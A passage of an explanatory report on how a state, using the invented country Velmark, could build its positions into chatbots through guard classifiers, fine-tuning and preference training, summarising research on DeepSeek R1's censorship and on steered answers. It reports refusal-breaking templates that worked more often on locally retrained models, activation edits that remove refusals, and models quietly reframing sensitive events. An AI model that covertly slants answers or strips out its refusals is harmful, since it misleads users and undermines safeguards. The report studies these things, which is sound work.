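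*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) suggests how to tell political control from general caution. A cautious model refuses many kinds of sensitive requests. If a model follows a state's boundaries, its refusals should depend more on whether a message concerns domestic politics and could bring people together to act than on whether it criticises the government. Testers could apply the same idea to a guard classifier by sending Velmark's guard a call for a peaceful march against Velmark's government and an identical call against Tasnia's. If the guard flags only the first, it is protecting Velmark's government rather than applying general caution about protests.

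### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate guard can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Take 10,000 messages, of which 1%, or 100, are forbidden. The guard catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 messages and wrongly flags 5% of 9,900, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged messages, only 95, or about 16%, are truly forbidden. In general, if π (pi) is the forbidden share of all messages, r the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags,

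share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Forbidden messages often make up less than 1% of messages. Chu and colleagues screened 21,012 different questions that people had asked a Taiwanese chatbot. Automated screening flagged 930 for human review, and the reviewers judged 48 unsafe. That is 0.23% of the total, or somewhat more if the screening missed any. The table applies the formula to several cases.

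| Case | Forbidden | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| The same guard with a higher threshold (invented rates) | 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Taiwanese questions, TWGuard's measured rates | 0.23% | 94% | 0.2% | 52% |
| Taiwanese questions, Qwen3Guard's strict mode (95% caught is assumed) | 0.23% | 95% | 3.9% | 5% |

Published precision scores overstate how reliable a classifier's flags would be in use, because test sets contain far more forbidden messages than real traffic does. In a test where a fifth of the messages were unsafe, 99.2% of TWGuard's flags were correct, but on real traffic about half would be wrong.

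Most wrong flags also affect people discussing politics and religion. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 messages are about these subjects, including all 100 forbidden ones. If 18 in every 21 wrong flags are on these subjects, the proportion that Chu's team found for Qwen3Guard's political false alarms, the guard would block about 424 of the 1,400 acceptable messages on them, or 30%. It would block less than 1% of acceptable messages on other subjects. An operator who looked only at the overall error rate of 5% would not see that a student writing about religious law has almost one question in three blocked.

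Repeated use makes a wrong block more likely. If the guard has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each message, the chance of at least one wrong block in 20 messages is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An operator could send flagged messages to human reviewers, but with 16% precision they would read about six private messages to find each forbidden one, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

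### Whose judgement, and in which language

A classifier built for a whole region applies one standard even where people in the region disagree. For FanarGuard, Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately left out differences among Arab communities and focused on points where Arab and Western views clearly diverge. But some of those points are disputed within Arab countries. Inheritance is on FanarGuard's list, for example, and in 2018 Tunisia's president proposed equal inheritance for women and men. The annotators came from two countries, neither in the Gulf, where Fanar is based.

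The developers examined the 17 answers that annotators disagreed on most. Four dealt with debatable questions, such as criticism of religion, and three were factual questions on sensitive topics, such as Western rules on LGBTQ+ matters, which some annotators may have been uncomfortable rating. Others contained invented facts or looked like marking mistakes. The developers acknowledge that the pool of annotators was small and may not represent the region, but argue that the annotators' lived experience still makes their judgements relevant. They chose a sliding score partly because people tend to disagree about how serious a breach is. An operator can then set its own cut-off, but a user who disagrees has no say in it.

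Shared languages cause similar problems. Chu and colleagues point out that a question about same-sex marriage might need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan, though people speak Mandarin in both. The word 媳婦 usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe messages in their test. About 69% of the missed messages were phrased as idle gossip questions, a Taiwanese internet habit that can convey an insult. Others used Taiwanese Hokkien words spelled with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. After further training on 16,267 local examples, the model missed 6% of unsafe messages.

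The other guards also have gaps in their coverage of dialects and languages. FanarGuard's Arabic training text was machine-translated, so it probably contains little spoken dialect. SEA-Guard does not include Khmer or Lao, and its developers say they lacked tests for those languages. These guards may therefore miss insults and block harmless questions when users mix languages.

The clearest evidence of political over-blocking also comes from Taiwan. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe messages in the Taiwanese test, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it meant for the island. Alibaba's definition of "politically sensitive" covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods, so the guard is stricter in practice than this definition.

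Before the Taiwanese test, Alibaba had published a third label, "controversial", to address such disputes. Operators can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Loose mode cut the false alarms in Taiwan to about a third. Chu's team objects that the label merely leaves the decision to the operator. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that over-censorship may affect legitimate discussion and say they addressed this with balanced data, human evaluation and usage policies. Their published test scores don't include a rate of wrongly flagged messages.

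The Taiwanese annotators, by contrast, marked a message unsafe only if it should be blocked outright. They left merely controversial messages to the chatbot because it can explain several points of view, while a classifier can only block or warn. Velmark could adopt this rule only if it trusted the chatbot's explanation of who owns the valley.

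## Changing the model's weights

A classifier can block the chatbot's answers about the Orren Valley but can't write the approved account. If the chatbot is to give that account without an instruction or a ministry paper in its context, Velmark has to train the model. Training changes the weights, θ, so every copy of them includes the change.

Developers usually retrain an existing model in up to three steps: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In each step, software runs the model on text and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from what the developers want. It then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The steps differ in the text they use and in the formula for the loss.

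### Continued pretraining on local text

In continued pretraining, developers take a model that has already been through pretraining and run it over more ordinary text, here in the national language. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

where w_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over all T positions. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore has most effect where the text surprises the model.

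Thailand's ThaiLLM project continued training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 64 billion tokens of Thai. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes doing the same for Hebrew with French, American and Chinese models, which have 24, 12 and 1.7 billion weights respectively. Many foreign models split common Hebrew words into many tokens, which makes texts longer to process, so the developers chose base models that do this less. They trained on all their text in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on a fifth of it again in sequences of up to 65,000.

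Extra pretraining is mainly meant to teach a model a language and local facts, but the choice of text can also shift the model's politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that it became more favourable to the Chinese government. Such text is hard to avoid. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the collections developers use for pretraining.

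Developers can also leave text out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, explains why the developers filtered Russian-language material more strictly than the rest. Russian law suppresses accounts that contradict the state's, so on some topics Russian web pages mostly repeat one view. The developers also point to a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024, and to European regulators' restrictions on Russian state-controlled sites. The filter protects the model from one government's influence, but the developers are also choosing whose account the model learns, based partly on other governments' decisions.

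Velmark could use this step to train the model on its own histories and newspapers. It would have little control over the result, though, because post-training would still shape how the model answers a student.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on example conversations, but usually computes it only on the tokens of the assistant's answers, so the model learns to write similar answers rather than to imitate the people asking.

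For Typhoon-S, the Thai recipe, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai used 340,000 examples: 200,000 of general English instructions, 100,000 of English conversations in which a model uses software tools, and 40,000 in Thai. For the Thai part they collected questions, many of them translated from real English ones, had a large Alibaba model write the answers, and threw out those that scored below 7 in automatic grading. The Thai examples made up only 12% of the total, but leaving them out lowered the score for following Thai instructions from 73.4% to 57.4%.

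Fine-tuning alone gave a brittle model, which scored 65.4% on a test of everyday Thai with some English mixed in. The developers then added on-policy distillation, which trains the model to bring its probabilities for every possible next token closer to those of a stronger "teacher" model. In a quarter of the training steps, the smaller model wrote the text itself, so that the teacher also gave probabilities for text containing the smaller model's mistakes. After this stage, which used 160,000 examples, the score rose to 93.4%.

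The developers then applied both stages to ThaiLLM's 8-billion-weight model, which took roughly 380 GPU-hours. The resulting model averaged 71.2 on tests written in Thai, compared with 66.7 for Alibaba's own assistant of the same size. It scored lower than Alibaba's assistant on English mathematics (71.6 against 81.2) and programming (33.5 against 63.4). In a separate experiment, the developers rewarded a model for correct answers to Thai legal questions. This kind of training mostly strengthens what a model has already learned, so they mixed in ordinary pretraining on Thai legal and local texts to add new knowledge.

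Jupiter-N, the British recipe, started from a much larger American model with 120 billion weights and used a cheaper technique. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B·A

W is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. r is the width of B and A, and α is a scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At r = 16, which Drayson used, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The training took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight GPUs, or 74 GPU-hours.

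Only 1,410 of Jupiter-N's roughly 116,000 training examples were about British culture. An Alibaba model generated them from descriptions of British customs in CultureBank, a public database, and people have not yet evaluated whether they made Jupiter-N's answers more British. The Welsh material was far larger, and Jupiter-N's score on a 50-question science test in Welsh rose from 54% to 72%, or nine more correct answers.

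Another 2,000 examples taught the model its new name and maker. Drayson had the base model answer questions about its identity under a system prompt with the right facts, then deleted the system prompt from the saved examples. After training on them, the model should give those answers without any prompt. Velmark could do the same with the valley by having the model answer a few thousand versions of the student's question with the ministry's paper in its context, deleting the paper from the saved examples, and training on them. In effect, this moves a position from s or D into θ.

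Retraining costs more when the model is larger or the project more ambitious. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained a Chinese model with 397 billion weights. The final run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Velmark might mark "The valley is Velmarian territory" as better than "The valley is disputed". Fine-tuning would show the model only the first answer. Preference training also teaches it to avoid the second, which is useful when the base model has learned that answer well.

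A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ (log p_θ(y_w | x) − log p_ref(y_w | x)) − (log p_θ(y_l | x) − log p_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and p_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number β, often about 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy, and a smaller β allows more movement. The square brackets contain the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer minus the change for the rejected one, and the loss falls as this difference grows.

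Take invented log-probabilities for Velmark's pair and β = 0.1.

| | Preferred: "Velmarian" | Rejected: "disputed" | Gap in changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, outcome A | −9 | −11 | 3 − (−3) = 6 | 0.44 |
| After training, outcome B | −12 | −14 | 0 − (−6) = 6 | 0.44 |

Before training, the model is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write the "disputed" sentence as the approved one. In both outcomes, the approved sentence ends up about seven times as likely as the "disputed" one, and the loss is the same, at −log σ(0.6) = 0.44. But in outcome B, the approved sentence is no more likely than it was at the start. Training has only made the "disputed" sentence less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other answers, perhaps a refusal or a vaguer way of saying the same thing. This is one reason developers usually fine-tune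 on the approved answers first.

Preference training takes little computing. *GAW-PO* (2026), which used part of the preference data for the open American model family OLMo 3, reports about 40 GPU-hours for a run over roughly 209,000 pairs. Preparing the pairs takes more work because they have to cover the many ways a student might ask a question. Neither Typhoon-S nor Jupiter-N included preference training. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai left it out deliberately because they wanted a recipe that small teams could follow.

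### Cultural fit and safety after local training

Training a model for a country doesn't guarantee that it learns much about the country, and it can weaken the base model's refusals of harmful requests. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested both in October 2025 in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They gave ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams.

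OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the Korean, Thai and Nordic models in their own languages, but it is probably far larger than most of them. It is fairer to compare a base model with its local versions, and in two such comparisons local training did not improve the score. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, answered 47.1% of the Thai questions correctly, and an earlier Typhoon model built on it answered 45.8%. On Norwegian questions, Llama scored 62.4% and a Swedish version for the Nordic languages scored 61.4%.

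Native speakers also rated the models' written answers from 1 to 5. They rated the Typhoon model's Thai much more fluent than Llama's (3.0 against 1.0), but its cultural fit slightly lower (3.0 against 3.5). In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored lower than Llama on both. Only 15 people rated answers across all six languages, so a difference of half a point means little.

Chae and colleagues tested safety with ten questions on crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each question into 75 templates, which are ready-made texts designed to stop a model from refusing, for a total of 750 prompts per model. The attacks worked on Llama 3 in 15.6% of cases, and two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic versions.

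One likely cause is that a model's tendency to refuse is also stored in its weights. Ordinary Thai or Norwegian text contains few refusals, so months of further training on it can erode that tendency unless developers include examples that maintain it. The test can't show which training step did the damage, and it used only ten questions and one kind of attack. Still, a ministry that tests its new model only on language and history could miss the problem.

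Jupiter-N suggests that the damage is avoidable. To stop the model from forgetting old skills, Drayson had the base model write 22% of the training examples and added some of the base model's original training data. The retrained model was still far from safe, but on a test of 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, the rate of harmful completion fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on.

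Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters report the closest test of changing a model's values. The company worked with Imperial College London to make Snowdon, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with different values. The large version's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 78.8. A smaller version's neutrality score rose from 78.5 to 91.5, and its adversarial score fell only from 89.2 to 87.7. The company's main model, Thomson, which went through more training, scored 97.3 for neutrality and 93.4 under adversarial testing. How much a change in values reduces safety therefore seems to depend a lot on how the model is trained.

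### What a trained-in position looks like

A tester can check whether a position is in the weights by running the model on their own computer with no system prompt, documents or filters. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-studied case. It normally writes out its reasoning before each answer, but on sensitive Chinese topics it often skipped this step and gave a stock reply.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1 censors. They drew 96 categories from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. An older set of questions was a poor guide to R1's censorship because OpenAI's o3-mini also declined about 83% of them. The team therefore dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept only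 those that R1 censored.

That left 10,030 English questions. R1 openly refused 2.7% of them and gave scripted answers favourable to China to the other 97.3%. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would come, without giving any history of the movement.

The original set contained only questions that R1 censored, so the team wrote 30 new ones for each category to test how consistent the censorship was. R1 censored every new question in 66 of the 96 categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine from 1959. When the team translated the original questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Positions trained into a model can be weaker in languages that its developers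 paid less attention to, so Velmark would have to include minority languages in its training examples.

DeepSeek's general model V3, which the company used in making R1, censored only 13.4% of the same questions, so much of R1's censorship probably came from later training. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, using about 800,000 of its outputs, censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. A model can apparently learn to reason from another model's answers without picking up its censorship, if few of those answers are political.

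Naseh and colleagues then deliberately transferred the censorship to another model. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus a few of R1's scripted answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 95.5%. With ten copies of a fixed refusal instead, it censored 98.5%. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. Because the Alibaba model was itself Chinese, the examples may have strengthened an existing tendency to censor.

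The behaviour also spread beyond Taiwan. The model began to censor questions on other Chinese topics, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on biology, chemistry and physics. If Velmark trained a model on a few dozen answers about the Orren Valley, the model could also give stock answers about other borders or rivers. Velmark could limit this by including ordinary answers to similar questions in the training data, much as the makers of guard classifiers include harmless messages.

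### Recognising a topic and choosing a response

Training like this does not have to erase what a model learned before. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined nine open-weight models, seven of them from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, to find where censorship happens. At each layer of its calculation, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict the text's topic from these numbers.

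Frank trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 matched ordinary ones, and they were right every time in all nine models. This proved nothing, because probes were just as good at separating food from technology and at learning randomly shuffled labels. A model represents each question with thousands of numbers, so a probe can always find some way to divide only 48 questions. In a harder test, Frank trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tried them on a sixth. They were still right 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models tested, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so all eight seem to have a general internal signal for politically sensitive Chinese topics.

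The models differ greatly in what they do after that. Human reviewers sorted 32 answers per model to sensitive questions in Chinese, and an answer can fall into more than one group.

| Model | Accurate | Party framing | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
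| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Frank calls the learned step from recognising a topic to choosing a kind of answer "routing". GLM-4-9B shows that a Chinese developer doesn't necessarily train its model to give the official line. In Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, probes also detected the topic, but the model refused none of the English questions and only 6% of the Chinese ones.

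In *R1dacted*, Naseh's team found that the distilled models censored almost nothing, but they tested them only in English. Frank's figures in the DeepSeek row are for Chinese, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. This version of the distilled model appears to be built on one of Alibaba's, so its Chinese answers may come from that base and not from R1.

To test whether the signal causes the censorship, Frank changed it while the model was answering. He took the average hidden state for sensitive questions, subtracted the average for ordinary ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. He then replaced each hidden state h with

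h′ = h − α · (h·v) · v

Here h·v is the amount of the signal in h. If h·v is 3 and α = 1, the formula subtracts 3 and leaves none. In Qwen3-8B the refusals stopped only at α = 8, which in this example would subtract 24 and leave −21. At α = 20 the answers became incoherent.

Frank reports that this restored accurate answers in three of four models (GLM-4-9B, the distilled DeepSeek and Phi-4-mini). But in the human-coded comparison, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and evasive answers in the party's style fell from six to four. GLM and Phi-4-mini had also rarely followed the party's line to begin with. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing, but only 1% of its answers were accurate. It named the wrong event in 39% of answers and the wrong date in another 20%. For example, it wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about Mao's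 Hundred Flowers campaign.

Other researchers have found supporting evidence. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a similar change to a larger Qwen3 model turned a refusal into a balanced answer about what young Chinese people think of their political system. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu and colleagues found that models could tell political criticism from calls to organise, yet some refused both. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) traces the routing in more detail, but it is a follow-up by Frank, so it isn't independent support.

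If Frank is right, training Velmark's chatbot would attach a new response to the topic but leave the old answer, "disputed", in the model. People who download the weights may then be able to restore the old answer.

### From refusals to steered answers

Unlike a refusal, a steered answer gives the student no sign that something is off limits. Frank argues from tests of Alibaba's Qwen models that steering has replaced refusal. He gave each model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party line).

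Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied the same question independently with models that process images. They showed nine open-weight models pictures related to sensitive topics, or named the subjects in text, in Chinese and English. Two AI models judged all 21,708 answers. The table shows both sets of results for successive Qwen generations.

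| Generation | Refusals, Frank | Steering score, Frank | Refusals, Yang and colleagues | State-aligned answers, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank describes a fall in refusals from 25% to zero, measured from Qwen3. The previous generation refused only one question, so refusals did not decline steadily. The steering score rose to its maximum but was already close to it at the start. The study has one author, and with 16 questions each answer moves the refusal rate by about six points. Two of Qwen3.5's 16 answers were also short stock replies that Gemini counted as refusals.

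Frank acknowledges that such small tests are unreliable. In a separate comparison of 46 models with eight questions each, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to refuse questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching ones about Western countries. With 32 questions, the gap shrank to 9 points. The AI judge is another weakness. In a related task, Gemini marked 43 answers as evasive in the party's style, but a human agreed on only 14.

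The rise in steering is much clearer in Yang's data, which has 2,412 answers per generation. The fall in refusals is less clear, since the refusal rate rose again in the last generation. Three human experts checked 200 of the answers, and the AI judges had missed more than half of those the experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as state-aligned. The four models also differ in size, and the last has a different design, so the trend doesn't prove that Alibaba chose steering over refusal.

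Not every slanted answer comes from deliberate tuning. In Yang's study, a French and an American model gave state-aligned answers 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese, compared with 7.1% and 18.7% for the Chinese models. The French and American developers had no obvious reason to train in this slant, so it more likely came from the Chinese text in pretraining.

About three quarters of the state-aligned answers substituted a harmless description for a sensitive one, such as calling a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square a military parade or a detention centre a place for vocational training. A simple search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in the data but only 4.6% of the steered answers. A regulator or newspaper that counts refusals could therefore conclude that a model had become more open when it had only switched from refusing to steering its answers.

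Refusals have not disappeared, however. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese-developed models refused requests about China more often than identical ones about a foreign or fictional country, and tended to refuse help with mobilising people even for peaceful events in support of the government. This pattern distinguishes political control from general caution. Many of those requests were for help doing something, while Frank and Yang's team mostly asked for explanations or descriptions. Developers may find it easier to supply an approved explanation than an approved way to protest. Velmark's chatbot could likewise give the student a confident paragraph about the valley's history but decline to write a leaflet for a march about it.

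## Experiments that compare prompting with fine-tuning

Velmark can write its position on the Orren Valley into the system prompt or train it into the weights. To find out which works better, a researcher would give the same model the position each way and compare the answers. None of the experiments below tests a state-imposed position this way, and perhaps no published experiment does. Researchers have compared the two methods mostly on cultural values, such as the importance of God, and on personality traits, such as sarcasm.

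### Distance from a population

Experiments on cultural values usually start from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, politics and family since 1981. Researchers tell a model to answer as a certain kind of person, then compare its answers with those of real people. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it would take to turn the model's answers into the people's, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps along the scale. For a question with a scale from 1 to 10, the distance as a fraction of its maximum is

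Ŵ = (1/9) · Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

where k runs from 1 to 9 and F(k) is the share of answers at k or below.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compares chatbot and human answers to a question about how important God is in people's lives. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model told to answer as such a man, chose 5 about 90% of the time. The distance between the model's answers and the men's was 0.365.

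The measure doesn't capture some kinds of disagreement between a model and a population. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 10 are both at a distance of 0.5, although the first agrees with nobody and the second agrees with half the people. A country-wide distance also doesn't account for who gave which answer, so a model that swapped the views of the young and the old could still get a perfect score.

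### The same model before and after survey training

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two methods directly. Each prompt described one real respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and how traditional the person was, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Ziaei trained some models on 100,000 answers to 15 survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six other questions. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's, so 1 is ideal. The distances here are in steps on the scale.

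| Model | Method | Exact answers | Distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | Prompt only | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B | Prompt and preference training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Prompt only | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Prompt and supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Prompt and preference training | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no post-training | Prompt only | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |

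Training on survey answers raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points but made the answers more uniform. The spread of the trained Tulu model's answers was 70% to 87% of the spread among real people for Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria, so its simulated Nigerians nearly all gave the same answers. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely answers come up more often, didn't restore the variety.

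The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks. Always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, and always giving its most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, which is better than any model Ziaei tested. A model with no post-training had the best distance. The description of the respondent stayed in the prompt after training, so the test compares a prompt with a prompt plus training and doesn't show whether training could replace the prompt.

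Czolgowski and Iyasele also kept the prompt in place. They used LoRA to train Bielik on about 1,200 survey answers typical of the five American groups it had matched worst, leaving out every question about religion. The training took under 14 minutes. On the question about God, the distance for those groups fell by an average of 16.8%. For the Chinese groups, which weren't part of the training, it rose by about 50%, because the training had pushed answers about God upwards for every group. The same method made Alibaba's Qwen3-4B worse on four of the five Chinese groups it was supposed to improve. These results come from one survey question and two trained models, so they are only indications, but they suggest a risk for a state with several religions. If Velmark trains its chatbot to match the majority's views, it may match the minority's less well than before.

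Other researchers have trained models on the full range of a country's survey answers instead of only the most common one. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that this improved predictions in seven models, even for countries, questions and an entire survey that were not in the training data. The models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do.

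Prompts alone also help, though unevenly. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Tao and colleagues in which telling later GPT models to answer as someone from a given country improved the match with national values for 71% to 81% of countries. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), software searched for the best wording of such prompts for an open-weight OpenAI model. The average match improved, but some countries were still poorly matched.

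Soft prompt tuning falls between prompting and fine-tuning. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a short sequence of artificial input tokens that act as a prompt. Nobody can read these tokens as text, so a leak like the one from Indus would reveal very little.

### How the task changes the answer

Survey experiments ask questions on their own, but people often ask a chatbot to write something. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the task changes the values in the answer. Five models compared pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" or which is more democratic. They did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each comparison was repeated 20 times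 per task, and the models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

The team compared every pair of tasks for each model and question, 300 comparisons in all, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of them. They also tested smaller changes on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between tasks, 3 of 30 between wordings of the question, and 8 of 150 between temperatures. About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had essentially no effect.

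A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving a million dollars or an AI avoiding shutdown. The overall order changed little between tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The team also calculated exchange rates, which measure how many times as much a model values one outcome as another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. With a gap that size, a model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in a news article might value it about five times as much in a Reddit post.

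Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when given no task and less when writing a video script. Having no task was therefore not a neutral baseline, and Velmark's testers could get the approved answer to "who owns the valley?" but miss a different one in a student's video script. The team tested only the models' existing preferences, in English. They didn't give any model a position by prompting or training, so how well a position given in either way holds up across tasks is still unknown.

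### Stable rankings and unstable scores

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, September 2026) reported that value scores do hold up under changes of this kind, in one sense. The team gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. One score is the share of a model's choices that were secular rather than religious, and the other is the share that favoured personal freedom over obedience. The team varied the theme, the model's role, the language (English or Russian) and the temperature, and checked whether the models' ranking stayed the same.

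They measured this with Kendall's W. If m conditions each rank n models without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Take three models and two conditions. If both conditions rank them 1, 2, 3, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8 and W is 1. If the last two models swap places in one condition, the totals are 2, 5 and 5, S is 6 and W is 0.75. Random rankings give an average of 1/m.

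| What changed | Models | W, religious or secular | W, obedience or freedom | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4 versions) | 20 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Theme (7) | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Language (2) | 11 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Temperature (2) | 11 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

All of these are well above chance. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly steady, but models in the middle moved a lot. T-Lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th on the freedom scale in one role and 4th in another.

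The scores changed much more than the ranking did. On average, models picked the secular or freer option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. On the freedom scale, the score of Sberbank's GigaChat 2 Max varied by 46 points between roles, while DeepSeek v3.2's varied by only 7. Switching to Russian changed scores by an average of about 3 points, and the scores of the two models from the Russian company Yandex changed no more than the others.

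This is consistent with Trhlik's result. A ministry could use the ranking to choose a base model near the religious end, but it would also need to know whether that model gives the approved answer in every role, which the ranking doesn't measure.

The benchmark also has a flaw that could make the ranking look steadier than it is. The team could classify the options automatically in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of these the secular or freer option came second. The order never changed, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look secular in every condition. An early trial found no large effect of order, but the team has no record of the trial's size.

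### Survey answers, open writing and behaviour under pressure

A chatbot could choose "Velmarian" in a multiple-choice test, call the valley disputed in an essay, and give up either answer when a student objects. Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, another 2026 benchmark, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how the same models completed open-ended scenarios. The median rank correlation was 0.04, or practically none. They also cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and what they did in a donation task.

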